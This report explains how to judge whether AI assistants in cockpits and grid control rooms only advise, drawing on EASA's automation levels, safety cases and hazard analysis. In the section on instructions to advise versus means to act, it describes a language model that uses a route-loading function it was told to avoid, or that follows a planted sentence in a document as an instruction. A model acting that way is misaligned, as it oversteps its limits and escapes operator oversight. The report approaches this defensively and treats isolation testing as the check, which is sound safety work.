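# Advisory-only AI assistants in cockpits and control rooms: what human oversight can and cannot guarantee

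## What an advisory-only assistant does and what its operator oversees

An advisory-only AI assistant, also called a passive tool, gives information or recommendations to the person in charge of an aircraft, a stretch of airspace or an industrial plant, but cannot act on the aircraft or plant. The person it advises, here called the operator, may be a pilot, an air traffic controller or a worker in the control room of, for example, a power grid. The operator decides what to do and carries it out.

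*Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) begins its review with CASSY, an experimental cockpit assistant of the 1990s that compared the pilot's actions with the situation and proposed corrections. Newer assistants can also process manuals in ordinary language, radio speech and video. Most are still in research or trials, and a few are in service.

### The four stages of a task

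To say that a tool "only advises", we need a way to divide a task into stages. The usual one comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which distinguishes four stages that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying out the action. Each stage has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic, so a machine can do all of one stage and none of the next.

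Congestion on a power grid means that some lines are about to carry more current than they safely can. Someone has to collect the measurements and the forecasts for the coming hours (gathering), work out which lines will overload and when (analysis), pick a remedy, such as reconnecting a substation so that the current takes another route (choice), and get the switches moved (carrying out). An advisory-only assistant may do the gathering and analysis by itself, and it may also propose a remedy. The operator still decides whether to move the switches and gets them moved.

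*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa et al., 2025) calls this arrangement "AI-assisted full human control". It distinguishes this from joint decision-making, in which the AI and the operator can each decide and act, and from full AI-based control, in which the operator directs autonomous functions and ideally does not need to intervene.

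Advisory-only tools differ most in how far they go towards choosing the action. One finds the right page of a manual, another lays out several plans with their drawbacks, and a third recommends a single action. The operator can decline the advice in each case, but the tool still changes the operator's work. Parasuraman and colleagues made the general point that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An operator who used to search for a remedy now judges one that a machine has found. The operator's check is this judgement of the advice before accepting or rejecting it.

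### Advice on request and unprompted advice

Some assistants wait for a question, while others give advice when they detect a problem. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025), a simulator prototype from Stanford University, does both. It connects a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to a simulated Airbus A320neo. In one scenario, a pilot flying from Miami to San Francisco notices a fuel imbalance between the wings and opens the assistant, which identifies a possible leak and lists diversion airports in order of priority. In the other, two hydraulic pumps fail on the final approach to Seattle. The aircraft's master warning triggers the assistant, which advises continuing with the landing because more systems may fail the longer the flight lasts.

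These situations differ for the person checking the advice. The pilot with the fuel imbalance has already noticed a problem and can judge the answer against a specific question. The pilot near Seattle gets a recommendation in the middle of a landing, possibly before forming any view of the failure. The absence of unprompted advice can also seem informative, so an operator who is used to alerts may take silence as a sign that all is well. Automation bias, the best-known human weakness in this field, includes both following automated advice and missing what it omits, without making adequate use of other evidence.

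Causse and colleagues describe two research assistants that give advice unprompted. HARVIS monitors a landing approach and suggests a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away) when speed, glide path or configuration leaves the limits that its designers derived from expert pilots. FETA tracks the pilot's eyes and plays a spoken alert such as "check speed" if the pilot has not looked at the airspeed indicator for an abnormally long time. However, spoken alerts can interfere with radio calls from air traffic control.

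### Systems in research, on trial and in service

GridOptions is a clear example of an advisory-only assistant in service. TenneT, the company that runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses it in its control room to propose ways to prevent congestion within the next 24 hours. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) divides the tool's use into twenty steps, all carried out by the operator. The operator opens the tool, chooses the data, reads what will happen under the default plan, finds the overloaded hours and lines, and then calls up alternative plans and compares them. In the last step, the operator opens a drawing of the substation that shows the exact switching actions.

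GridOptions offers several plans, with evidence for and against each, rather than one recommendation to accept or refuse. When it was evaluated, its only users were eight senior operators. Viebahn and colleagues say future releases might share more of the work between the operator and the AI. "Advisory-only" therefore describes a particular release, and an approval based on that description has to be tied to that release.

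Other grid companies are developing similar tools. NESO, Great Britain's electricity system operator, found that 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States had partly developed and operational tools that search for better ways to configure a network, some of which support control-room staff. NESO still considered the technology to be at an early stage.

In air traffic control, comparable assistants are research projects. APSARA, from a European project called TRUSTY, is for remote towers, where controllers manage an airfield remotely through cameras. According to Causse and colleagues, it combines the video with radio traffic, predicts dangerous events such as wind shear or an aircraft on a runway where it should not be, and marks them on the controller's screen with an explanation. The controller then takes any action needed.

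Stanford and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have probably run the most realistic trial of a cockpit assistant so far, testing theirs in flight. It runs on an iPad and searches manuals and checklists when a pilot faces, for instance, an unexplained warning light. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) reports that 24 pilots flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, with and without the assistant. In January 2026 the researchers were still analysing the results.

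Beach compares the system to a highly advanced "Ctrl + F", the keyboard shortcut for finding a word in a document. The comparison is helpful but slightly understates the risk of error, because Ctrl + F shows the original text, while the Stanford system writes an answer using retrieval-augmented generation. LeRAAT, which comes from the same laboratory, illustrates how this works. The software cuts the manuals into short overlapping passages and turns each passage, along with the pilot's question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then picks the ten passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and passes them to a language model with the flight data and active warnings. The model writes the answer, which can be wrong even where the manual is right. Schlichting and colleagues acknowledge that such models can "hallucinate", meaning that they produce false statements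 in fluent prose, and the team behind the flight trial says that it worked extensively to reduce this risk. The operator still has to check for such errors, which ordinary document search does not introduce.

CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes AIR-DA, the Airborne Digital Assistant, which Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed within JARVIS. This European Union project is also building assistants for air traffic controllers and airport operators. DLR (2025), the German Aerospace Center, tested AIR-DA in a simulator with 21 commercial pilots in autumn 2025. During taxiing and take-off, AIR-DA follows the radio exchange with air traffic control and helps the pilot keep to instructions and clearances. In cruise it supports decisions about the rest of the flight, and later it helps prepare the arrival. By August 2026, CORDIS listed validation reports for all three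 JARVIS assistants.

Every function DLR describes is a form of support, which is consistent with AIR-DA being advisory-only but doesn't prove it. DLR is studying how much such an assistant can help a pilot who flies a commercial aircraft alone for part or all of a flight. No second pilot would be there to question the advice, so the operator's check would depend on one person.

The Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial is seeking its first customers for FOR-DEC AI, software that guides a crew through an emergency such as smoke in the cockpit. It is named after a method that crews already use, and follows the same steps: facts, options, risks, decision, execution, check. In September 2026 it was one of ten finalists, from 50 submissions, in a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) competition. AVweb quotes the company as saying, "The pilot remains the decision-maker." In its investor brochure,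 *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, the company claims validation in its own A350 simulator and asks for money to pursue certification. This is the developer's claim about its own product and still needs independent testing. The brochure also lists "decision" and "execution" among the steps but does not specify who performs them.

Two systems from LOKI, a four-year DLR project, illustrate the boundary of the category. The Intelligent Pilot Assistance System is advisory-only because it only recommends alternate routes and diversion airports to pilots. The other system, a digital air traffic controller named DIRC, is not advisory-only. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, DIRC independently performs selected tasks and coordinates with the human controller on who does what. CODA, another research system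 for controllers that Causse and colleagues review, is also outside the category. It gives recommendations, but it can also manage non-critical aircraft by itself, and a single function of that kind is enough to exclude a tool.

Swissgrid (2026), which runs the Swiss transmission grid, already uses an AI tool that decides how much control energy (the reserve power that balances supply and demand) the grid needs and activates it automatically, while operators keep an overview. Marketing terms do little to distinguish such systems from advisory ones. FlightGlobal's report on the Stanford "AI copilot" also covers a Reliable Robotics system that automates every phase of a flight, and the US Air Force supports the testing of both.

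### Who oversees what

Human oversight of an advisory-only assistant happens in two places. One is during the work, when the operator accepts or refuses each recommendation, often with seconds or minutes to decide. At Swissgrid, by contrast, operators monitor a process that runs without their approval of each activation.

The operator's employer and its regulator oversee the tool. They decide whether it may enter the cockpit or control room and for which operating domain, meaning the range of conditions its developers designed and tested it for. They also have to notice if it gets worse. Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, had this kind of oversight in mind when he said an AI-based traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that continuous safety assessment was to support the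 system once in service. EASA's general rules for AI, which cover systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, are still at the proposal stage, AVweb reports. A separate EASA concept paper also covers advanced automation, which the agency calls Level 3.

Neither kind of oversight can replace the other. Only the operator can stop a particular piece of wrong advice before it takes effect. But the operator sees a handful of recommendations per shift, too few to show whether the assistant errs once in 100 times or once in 1,000. The organisation can estimate the error rate from a year of records, but by then the recommendations in those records have already had their consequences.

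In this report, authority means the power to make a decision and have it carried out, and accountability means the duty to answer for it and bear the consequences if it was wrong. An advisory-only assistant is built so that the operator has authority over the action. Accountability is a separate matter that depends on law, contracts and the organisation's own rules. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), an article about air taxis, similarly distinguishes between what authority people delegate to machines and who remains responsible when things go wrong.

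### An invented example and two disputed claims

In this invented example, an advisory-only assistant in a grid control room gives 10,000 recommendations a year, or about 27 a day. One in 100 is wrong, meaning a competent operator with all the facts and enough time would have declined it. That makes 100 wrong recommendations a year, or one every three or four days. The operators' catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations they recognise and do not follow, is 70%, so they stop 70 errors a year and act on the other 30.

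| In one year | Number |
|---|---|
| Recommendations | 10,000 |
| Correct | 9,900 |
| Wrong | 100 |
| Wrong, and the operator declines | 70 |
| Wrong, and the operator follows | 30 |

Nobody in the control room knows in advance which 100 recommendations are wrong. Nor can anyone identify them directly from the log afterwards, because the 30 errors that operators followed are recorded as accepted advice, just like thousands of good recommendations. The example also does not specify how many of the 9,900 correct recommendations the operators turn down, and these false rejections can do harm too.

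People who introduce or approve advisory-only assistants disagree about two claims. The first is that human oversight matters little once the assistant is good, because the operator has fewer errors to catch. The second is that accountability stays with the operator, who still makes the final decision. An organisation that accepted both claims would be holding its operators accountable for a check it considered nearly worthless.

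## Deciding whether a tool only advises

Both claims assume that the tool only advises, and someone has to establish that before debating the operator's check. A supplier's assurance that the pilot decides, such as Kairós Aeroespacial's, is not enough, because it would also be true of software that reconfigured the aircraft as soon as the pilot agreed. EASA has published a scheme for distinguishing tools that only advise from those that do more. The scheme is for aviation, but most of its reasoning also applies to control rooms.

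### EASA's levels

EASA classifies an AI system by how it divides work with the person using it, the "end user". In March 2024 the agency set out sub-levels and boundary rules in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning. In June 2026 it opened a draft successor, Proposed Issue 3, for ten weeks of comment (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the scheme to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts instead of learning from examples. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog summary of the draft's opening chapters, reports that the draft explicitly includes large language models and keeps the sub-levels. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described four broad levels. The lowest, Level 0, is not in Issue 2.

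| Level | Name | What the AI does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it |
| 1A | Human augmentation | Gathers, organises or predicts information for the operator | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Human assistance | Helps the operator choose between courses of action | Decides and acts |
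| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Carries out actions automatically, and may select them | Directs the system and can intervene in every action |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Takes some decisions itself and reallocates tasks with the operator as the situation changes | Shares authority and can still intervene |
| 3A | Advanced automation, safeguarded | Decides and acts | Steps in when alerted |
| 3B | Advanced automation, non-supervised | Decides and acts | Has no part in the operation |

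Neither issue is law, but EASA can already refer to Issue 2 in individual certification projects. The detailed boundary rules below come from Issue 2, and an applicant should compare them with the final text of Issue 3.

An advisory-only assistant belongs at Level 1. It is 1B if it helps the operator select a course of action, even if there are only two options, such as accepting a suggested radio frequency or amending it. Otherwise it is 1A, as when it sorts incoming messages or predicts where a storm will be in an hour.

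Under EASA's rules, a system with several functions takes the highest level that any of them reaches, and keeps that level even when the crew uses only the simpler functions. An applicant in doubt should assume the higher level. EASA also warns against dividing a system into very small functions, because some of these run without human involvement and would raise the level needlessly. The unit to classify is the task that the operator and the system perform together, such as choosing a diversion airport.

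### The boundary between Level 1 and Level 2

At Level 1, the operator makes every decision and carries out every action. For EASA, Level 2A begins when the system carries out actions automatically, even if a human made the decision. Its example is an assistant that automatically configures the aircraft for the approach. The pilot may have chosen the configuration, but the assistant applies it.

Asking who has the final say can't distinguish level 1B from level 2A. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval, and it gives the operator full authority at 1A, 1B and 2A. The operator's authority first becomes partial at 2B. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would caution against rules that could be read as granting AI even limited operational authority. Under EASA's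 definitions, that objection applies to 2B and above, so it wouldn't rule out a 2A system that moves the controls.

Issue 2 is not entirely consistent about the boundary. In a note to the classification rules, EASA accepts that a Level 1 system may act automatically in some operations and says this does not affect its level. In one worked example, software recognises a radio frequency spoken by air traffic control and suggests it to the pilot. EASA classifies this software as 1B whether the pilot tunes the radio by hand or the software sends the frequency to the avionics after the pilot accepts it, although the two versions need different levels of assessment.

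There are two plausible explanations, though EASA gives neither. First, the classification covers only the parts of a system that use machine learning, so if conventional software does the tuning, the AI part arguably only makes a suggestion. Second, the example mentions the standby frequency, which does not affect communication until the pilot switches to it. An applicant might get 1B status on either ground, but the tool could still act on the aircraft, so it would not be advisory-only as this report uses the term. EASA's Level 1 is therefore slightly wider than the advisory-only category, and an organisation that wants to rely on a tool being passive has to check the whole path from the recommendation to the equipment.

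### Six tests

Developers have a reason to want their tools classified as Level 1. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035, and he advised training organisations to focus on Level 1 for now. Anyone judging a tool therefore needs questions that don't depend on the developer's label.

To determine whether the tool can send any command, someone has to trace every route by which its output reaches equipment, including routes through conventional software. The dangerous route is often indirect. Suppose a grid forecasting tool has no control functions, but another program reads its forecast and automatically activates reserve power. An error in the forecast then affects the grid before any operator has reviewed the forecast.

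If one press both accepts the advice and executes it, the tool is at 2A, because everything after the press is automatic. The supplier may argue that the operator sends the command, since nothing happens without the press, but that is a fair description only of the decision. The design also removes a chance to notice errors. An operator who has to set up the action separately goes through its content again, as GridOptions users do when they open the drawing of the substation. A button marked "accept" can also mislead, because a busy operator may press it to acknowledge a message.

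If a tool starts a 30-second countdown and acts unless the operator cancels, the tool has made the decision and the operator has a veto. EASA's example of a 2A system is one that continues an automatic landing at decision height, the point at which the crew must either land or go around, though the pilot can override it. Silence can also count as consent when the tool sends no commands to equipment. In a control room, for example, the assistant's plan might become the official plan at the start of each hour unless someone objects, and field crews would then carry it out. Even with no electronic connection to the switches, the tool's output would take effect without anyone having chosen it.

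A tool that hides or ranks information so that the operator sees only one option reduces how much the operator decides. Its EASA level stays the same, since the agency accepts a tool that shows only a subset of the alternatives as 1B. But a filter that removes nine of ten options leaves the operator little of the choice, because the operator can't judge options that never appear. An assessment should therefore check whether the operator can bring up what the tool left out, and why, in the time available.

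A tool does more than advise if a procedure obliges the operator to follow its advice. Pilots, for example, must follow certain collision-avoidance advice, even though the device that gives it may have no control over the aircraft. In such cases the human only carries out the machine's decision. Procedures can also easily create a weaker obligation by accident. If operators must justify every refusal in writing but may accept advice without comment, they have a reason to accept it whenever they are unsure.

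Whether a tool only advises depends partly on whether the operator has time to do anything but follow it. Suppose advice arrives 40 seconds before the operator must have finished acting. Reading it takes 10 seconds, comparing it with the instruments takes 25 and carrying it out takes 15, for a total of 50. The operator can act on the advice or check it, but not both. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. The agency reasons similarly about AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work. It says a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but an organisation that relies on unverified output in a safety-related activity should qualify the tool to match the risk.

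A tool is not advisory-only if it can send commands, carries out its advice when the operator accepts it, or treats silence as consent. An organisation should treat such a tool as Level 2A or higher. A tool can remain technically advisory-only when it hides options, when operators must follow its advice, or when they have too little time to assess it, but they may then have no real choice. In that case, the organisation has no grounds for counting the operator's check as a protection until it has fixed the display, the procedure or the timing.

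### Three versions of a diversion adviser

To see how the tests work together, suppose an airline is considering three versions of an assistant that helps pilots choose where to land when a technical fault in cruise forces them to divert. The first lists the airports within range, with distance, runway length and weather. The second recommends one airport and gives its reasons. The third also recommends one airport, but has a confirmation button that loads the new route into the flight management computer, which the autopilot is following.

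| Test | Lists airports | Recommends an airport | Loads the route on one confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it send a command? | No | No | Yes |
| Does one press accept and execute? | No | No | Yes |
| Does silence count as consent? | No | No | No |
| Can the pilot see only one option? | No, but a filter may hide some | Yes, unless it also shows alternatives | Yes, unless it also shows alternatives |
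| Must the pilot comply? | Depends on the airline's procedure | Depends on the airline's procedure | Depends on the airline's procedure |
| Is there time to do anything else? | Usually, in cruise | Usually, in cruise | Usually, in cruise |
| EASA level | 1A or 1B | 1B | 2A |

The listing version can contain an error that is very hard to see, even though it looks the safest. Suppose it drops every airport with a runway shorter than 2,400 metres, although this aircraft, at its present weight and with its present fault, could land safely on 2,000. The nearest suitable airport has a 2,200-metre runway, so it never appears. The pilot sees nine reasonable airports and has no sign that a tenth was left out. The filter also affects the classification, because a list of airports the tool classes as suitable helps with the choice, whereas a complete list in order of distance organises information and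 fits 1A. The rule for doubtful cases therefore points to 1B for the filtered list.

With the recommending version, the pilot types the new destination into the flight management computer. This gives the pilot another chance to question the choice, but it also takes time and allows typing errors, which is why a developer would propose automatic loading. The loading version might well be the better product for a crew with a serious fault to handle, but it needs to be assessed as a system that acts. That assessment should cover what happens if it loads a route other than the one on the pilot's screen.

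A developer might offer a compromise in which the confirmation creates only a draft route, which the pilot has to review and activate. The developer could argue for 1B because this resembles the standby radio frequency, and the pilot would get a meaningful second check. But the assistant would still be writing data into the avionics, so the airline could no longer defend the tool by saying it has no connection through which to do harm.

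### Instructions to advise and the means to act

A language model instructed only to advise may still be able to act. The model produces text. Developers let it do more by giving it a list of functions, such as "get weather" or "load route", and the surrounding software runs whichever function the model names. A developer can leave "load route" on the list and instruct the model never to use it, or to use it only after the pilot agrees.

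An instruction telling the model only to advise is one more piece of text for it to process, along with the manuals, the weather reports and the pilot's question. The model may apply the instruction wrongly in an unusual situation, or it may treat a sentence in one of the documents as a competing instruction. If the assistant has no "load route" function and its computer has no connection to the flight management computer, a faulty or manipulated model can still give bad advice, but it cannot change the route itself.

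The two arrangements also need different evidence. Trials can provide only statistical evidence that a model will follow an instruction. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 trials and the model never sends a command. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no commands would be (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%. The trials therefore rule out rates above roughly 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. In the control room from the earlier example, with its 10,000 recommendations a year, the model could still send about three unwanted commands a year. This estimate assumes that the trials resemble real operation, which is hardest to ensure for rare emergencies and deliberate attacks.

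To prove that the assistant has no means to act, the organisation has to examine its connections and permissions. It needs a complete list of the links between the assistant and everything else, and the direction of each, including maintenance ports, software updates and shared user accounts. The simplest case is a tablet with no data link to the aircraft. Some links carry data in only one direction. On an ARINC 429 data line, a type common in airliners, one device transmits and the others only receive. Where the network allows traffic both ways, the organisation has to show that the receiving equipment rejects commands from the assistant.

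A tester should then replace the model with a program that deliberately tries to send commands over every link, and confirm at the receiving end that nothing changes. The result doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it stays valid if the developer later installs a different model on the same hardware with the same connections and permissions. In the radio example, EASA similarly says that if the software can exchange data with the avionics, the check-and-validation function, data integrity and security all need further assessment. Isolation proves that the assistant cannot act, but its advice could still be unsafe to follow.

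### How a tool crosses the boundary after approval

The diversion adviser could pass through all three versions in a series of updates. The first release lists airports, and pilots ask for a recommendation. Once the tool recommends an airport, they complain about having to type it in, so the developer adds the loading button, which makes the tool a 2A system. A later release might add a countdown for crews too busy to press the button. Each update looks like a small improvement to the screen, and if the airline treats it as one, nobody asks whether the original approval still applies.

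EASA classifies a system by its full capability, so an airline that buys the release with loading disabled has, on a plain reading, still bought a 2A system. A technician or a configuration error could also enable loading later. An airline that wants a passive tool would be safer having the developer remove both the function and the connection.

Controls on the AI model alone would miss this kind of change. Halldale reports that EASA's proposed rules forbid learning during operation in certified environments and require model updates to be controlled and documented. But the model can stay the same when a loading button is added, or when the flight management computer is updated to accept routes from tablets it previously ignored.

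Some changes involve no software. An airline may rewrite its procedure so that pilots must follow the recommended diversion, or a grid company may cut a shift from two operators to one and leave nobody with time to check the advice. European air traffic management rules treat procedures, people and equipment as one "functional system", and providers put changes to any of them through their change management process. EASA notes that the competent authority approves the complete change. An order that controllers must follow an assistant's advice would count as a change to the system under that definition, even if the code stayed the same.

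Organisations elsewhere can get much the same effect by making the answers to the six tests and the list of permitted connections conditions of the approval. Anyone who changes the tool, the equipment around it, the procedure or the staffing then has to repeat the tests, and a different answer to any of them reopens the approval.

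## What a safety case may claim because a tool is passive

Even if an organisation has traced every connection and shown that its assistant has no means of acting, it still needs a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The assistant's passivity supports two claims in that argument.

A safety case may claim that a passive tool cannot command the aircraft or plant. The tool therefore cannot send a spurious switching command, send a correct command at the wrong moment, or conflict with the operator's inputs to the same controls.

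A safety case may also claim that the operator can ignore the output. If the operator doesn't act on a recommendation, it has no effect on the equipment, and the instruments, alarms and automatic protections work as they did before the tool was introduced. This is true only if the organisation has left them in place. If a control room removes an old overload alarm because the assistant also predicts overloads, the tool is still passive, but the operators can no longer safely ignore it.

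Neither guarantee limits how much harm wrong advice can do. When an operator follows it, the equipment carries out the resulting command like any other from an authorised person. Automatic protections may block some harmful commands, but the worst case is still the most harmful thing the advice could lead an operator to do or fail to do.

A safety case therefore needs separate evidence that the advice is correct, complete and timely, that the operator is attentive, and that operation remains safe if the tool fails after people have come to depend on it. The tool's passivity does not guarantee any of these.

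### The hazard analysis

In its 2024 guidance, EASA expects applicants to list the ways an AI component can fail and to evaluate how each failure could be detected. For an advisory tool, the list should also include cases where the software works as designed but makes the operator perform worse. The table applies this to an assistant that proposes ways to relieve congestion on a power grid. "Independent evidence" means evidence that does not come from the assistant or its sources.

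| Failure | Effect | Who could detect it | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | The operator relieves one line and overloads another | The operator, before switching | A separate calculation using separate measurements |
| Missing advice | Nobody prepares for an overload | The operator | A conventional alarm, or a routine review of the forecast |
| Late advice | The operator acts on old data or runs out of time | The operator | Live meters and a separate clock |
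| Distraction | The operator misses another event | A colleague | The colleague's own view of the grid |
| Loss of the tool | The work exceeds what the shift can do by hand | The operator sees the outage; the organisation must find the dependence beforehand | Timed exercises without the tool |
| Use outside the operating domain | The operator gets plausible advice that nobody has tested | The operator or a separate monitor | Written limits, outage schedules and weather reports |

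Operators often cannot tell from their instruments that advice is wrong until they have acted on it. Suppose the assistant recommends a switching action that would overload line B. The meter on line B shows a healthy current because the overload hasn't happened yet. To catch the error before switching, the operator needs a prediction, such as a load-flow calculation of how the current would divide among the lines afterward. If a safety case relies only on the operator monitoring the instruments, the evidence needed to catch an error like this will appear only after the operator has made it.

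Missing advice is harder to catch, because there is nothing on the screen to judge. It also doesn't appear in the error rate. If the assistant in the invented control room failed to warn of 20 overloads a year, one in 100 of its recommendations would still be wrong and the catch rate would still be 70%, because both figures cover only advice the assistant gave. To measure omissions, the organisation has to count the occasions when advice was due, using measured overloads and conventional alarms instead of the assistant's log.

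Advice that was correct when the assistant took its measurements may be wrong by the time the operator reads it, because the grid has changed. Suppose the assistant takes measurements at 10:00 and calculates for four minutes. When the operator reads the result at 10:06, a wind farm has already added 200 megawatts. Timestamps on both the input data and the answer would let the operator see how old the data is and compare a few values with live meters. If the software freezes, an old "no congestion" message can look the same as a new one, so a separate program should check that the assistant is still updating.

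An assistant can distract the operator even when every recommendation is right, as when spoken cockpit alerts interfere with radio calls. The equipment will not act on the advice, but the operator still has to read or hear it before deciding to ignore it. A distracted operator will also find it hard to notice the distraction. A second person, if there is one, may notice it. Otherwise, the organisation has to look for the effect before the tool enters service, for example by measuring in a simulator how quickly operators notice an unrelated fault with and without the assistant running.

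The effect of losing the assistant depends on how the organisation has changed since introducing it. Suppose operators used to resolve three congested hours per shift by hand, at 20 minutes each. With the assistant, each takes five minutes, so the company runs the grid closer to its limits and accepts 12 congested hours per shift. The workload is still one hour, but if the assistant fails, those 12 congested hours need four hours of manual work. The company should therefore set out in the safety case what it will do when the assistant fails, such as reducing power flows to restore wider margins, and show that the staff on shift can do it in time.

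A tool used outside its operating domain may give no warning. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that AI systems may stop answering at the limits of their domain, or may suggest made-up solutions without disclosing that they are made up. An operator can deal with a tool that stops answering if the shift can work without it. If the tool suggests a made-up solution, the operator has to recognise that the advice is wrong, in conditions where they may also have little experience.

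EASA expects developers to monitor for inputs outside the domain and to provide alerts and procedures for when they occur. Monitoring is fairly simple when the inputs are a few numbers, such as temperature and wind speed. It is much harder for images or ordinary language, for which EASA suggests a separate detector that looks for data unlike the training data. Even with numbers, each value can be within its limits while the combination is new. For example, an assistant's training data might include outages of each of two major lines into a region, but never both at once. The operator could catch this from the maintenance schedule, provided the tool's documentation mentions the gap.

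Developers can't easily test every such combination. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA requires evidence that the domain has no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into small cells to see how well the data cover each one. Ten variables with ten bands each produce 10 billion cells, and a million test cases could reach at most 0.01% of them. Many cells describe impossible or irrelevant conditions, but someone has to identify them.

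### When the tool and the operator share a source of error

Engineers often duplicate a function so that one unit can compensate for the other's errors. EASA warns that this improves reliability as much as expected only if the two units' errors are uncorrelated, and tells applicants to check that they are. Having an operator check a machine's advice is also a form of duplication, so the same caution applies to the operator's errors and the machine's.

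In the invented control room, one recommendation in 100 is wrong and operators catch 70% of the errors, so 0.3% of recommendations (0.01 × 0.3) are both wrong and followed. Now suppose half the errors come from a faulty sensor that the operator also reads. The operator checks the advice against the sensor, finds that they agree and accepts it. Operators catch only 10% of these errors but still catch 70% of the rest.

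| Source of the error | Wrong recommendations a year | Caught | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared sensor | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Anything else | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 60 |

The share that is wrong and followed doubles to 0.6%, although the assistant is no less accurate and the operators are no less careful. In general, if e is the error rate, s is the share of errors with a common source, and c₁ and c₂ are the catch rates for shared and other errors, the share of recommendations that are wrong and followed is:

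e × [s(1 − c₁) + (1 − s)(1 − c₂)]

With these numbers, a second sensor would reduce the number of wrong recommendations operators follow more than better training would. If training enabled operators to catch every error that didn't come from the sensor, they would still follow 45 wrong recommendations a year. If a second, independent sensor raised the catch rate for sensor errors to 70%, they would follow 30. A perfect AI model fed by the same single sensor would make 50 errors a year instead of 100, but operators would still follow 45 of them.

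These catch rates are invented, and only tests with operators can supply real ones. Before running any tests, though, the organisation should look for shared sources by tracing the assistant's inputs and the operator's evidence back to their origins for each type of wrong advice. Two screens may take their values from one sensor. A load-flow program may use the same demand forecast as the assistant, and a pilot may check advice against the same out-of-date manual that the assistant quotes. The assistant's explanation is not independent evidence either, since the error that produced the advice can also produce a convincing reason for it.

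### Independent verification and tool qualification

Qualification means formal evidence that a tool is dependable enough for a stated use. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA says a tool's need for qualification depends on whether someone fully and independently verifies its output.

EASA offered this position as a contribution to discussion, and it concerns AI tools that approved organisations use in their work, so it does not exempt cockpit assistants. The principle is still a useful test for an advisory-only tool, because a supplier may well argue that the operator verifies everything.

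That argument fails in the invented control room. The operators' checks miss 30 of 100 errors, so they are not full verification, and they are not independent when they use the assistant's own sensor. They also don't cover advice the assistant should have given but did not. The organisation relies on the assistant to be right in cases where operators would miss an error, so it needs evidence about the assistant for those cases.

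Some tasks allow a stronger check. The grid company could run every proposed plan through a conventional load-flow program, using separately obtained measurements and forecasts, and reject any plan that overloads a line. If the program is dependable, the company could claim that each accepted plan has been independently verified to avoid overloads. It could not claim that the plan was the best available, or that the assistant had found every hour that needed a plan. Similarly, a pilot who opens the manual at the page an assistant cites can confirm the quotation, but may miss an exception on a later page.

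Whether full verification is practical depends on how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one. Finding a good switching plan means searching many combinations, while checking one plan takes a single set of calculations. But checking that an assistant's summary of a long document omits nothing relevant may take as long as reading the document. For that kind of task, an organisation either verifies fully and loses most of the time it hoped to save, or relies on the tool.

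A second AI model is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. EASA's proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, exclude AI verification tools that lack independent human checks, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on the drone-regulation website 120magl. Two models may also share training data, and would then tend to make the same mistakes.

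### Assurance levels and EASA's limits on machine learning

In aviation, the more serious a component's failure could be, the more evidence the component needs. Development assurance levels for aircraft systems run from A, for failures that could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E, for failures with no effect on safety. Air traffic management has its own scales, including software assurance levels (SWAL), which start at 1 for the most critical software.

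A supplier can't justify putting a tool at the bottom of the scale just because it is passive. If there is a fire on board and the diversion adviser's list omits the nearest suitable airport, the crew may fly on to one that is too far away. Whether the omission could be catastrophic depends on whether the crew has another quick way to find the airport. If a moving map shows every airport within range, the airline can reasonably argue that the failure is less serious. But the map is then part of the safety argument, and the airline has to show that the map doesn't use the same database as the adviser.

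The 2024 guidance restricts how critical a machine-learning component can be. For supervised learning, which trains a model on examples with known answers, EASA said it would initially accept no components at levels A or B for aircraft, at SWAL 1 or 2, or at levels 1 to 3 on a further scale called AL. That leaves C as the highest aircraft level open to such a component. For unsupervised learning, which uses data without known answers, EASA would accept only level D, SWAL 4 or AL 5. It cited limited experience in operation and the lack of accepted ways to meet some of the objectives for the most critical systems.

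These exclusions depend on the assurance level and make no exception for Level 1, so they apply to advisory tools as well as to tools that act. Aviation developers can sometimes assign a part a lower assurance level than its function would require because another part backs it up, which is a common way around such limits. EASA's guidance does not allow this for parts inside an AI component, although separate AI components in one system can have different levels.

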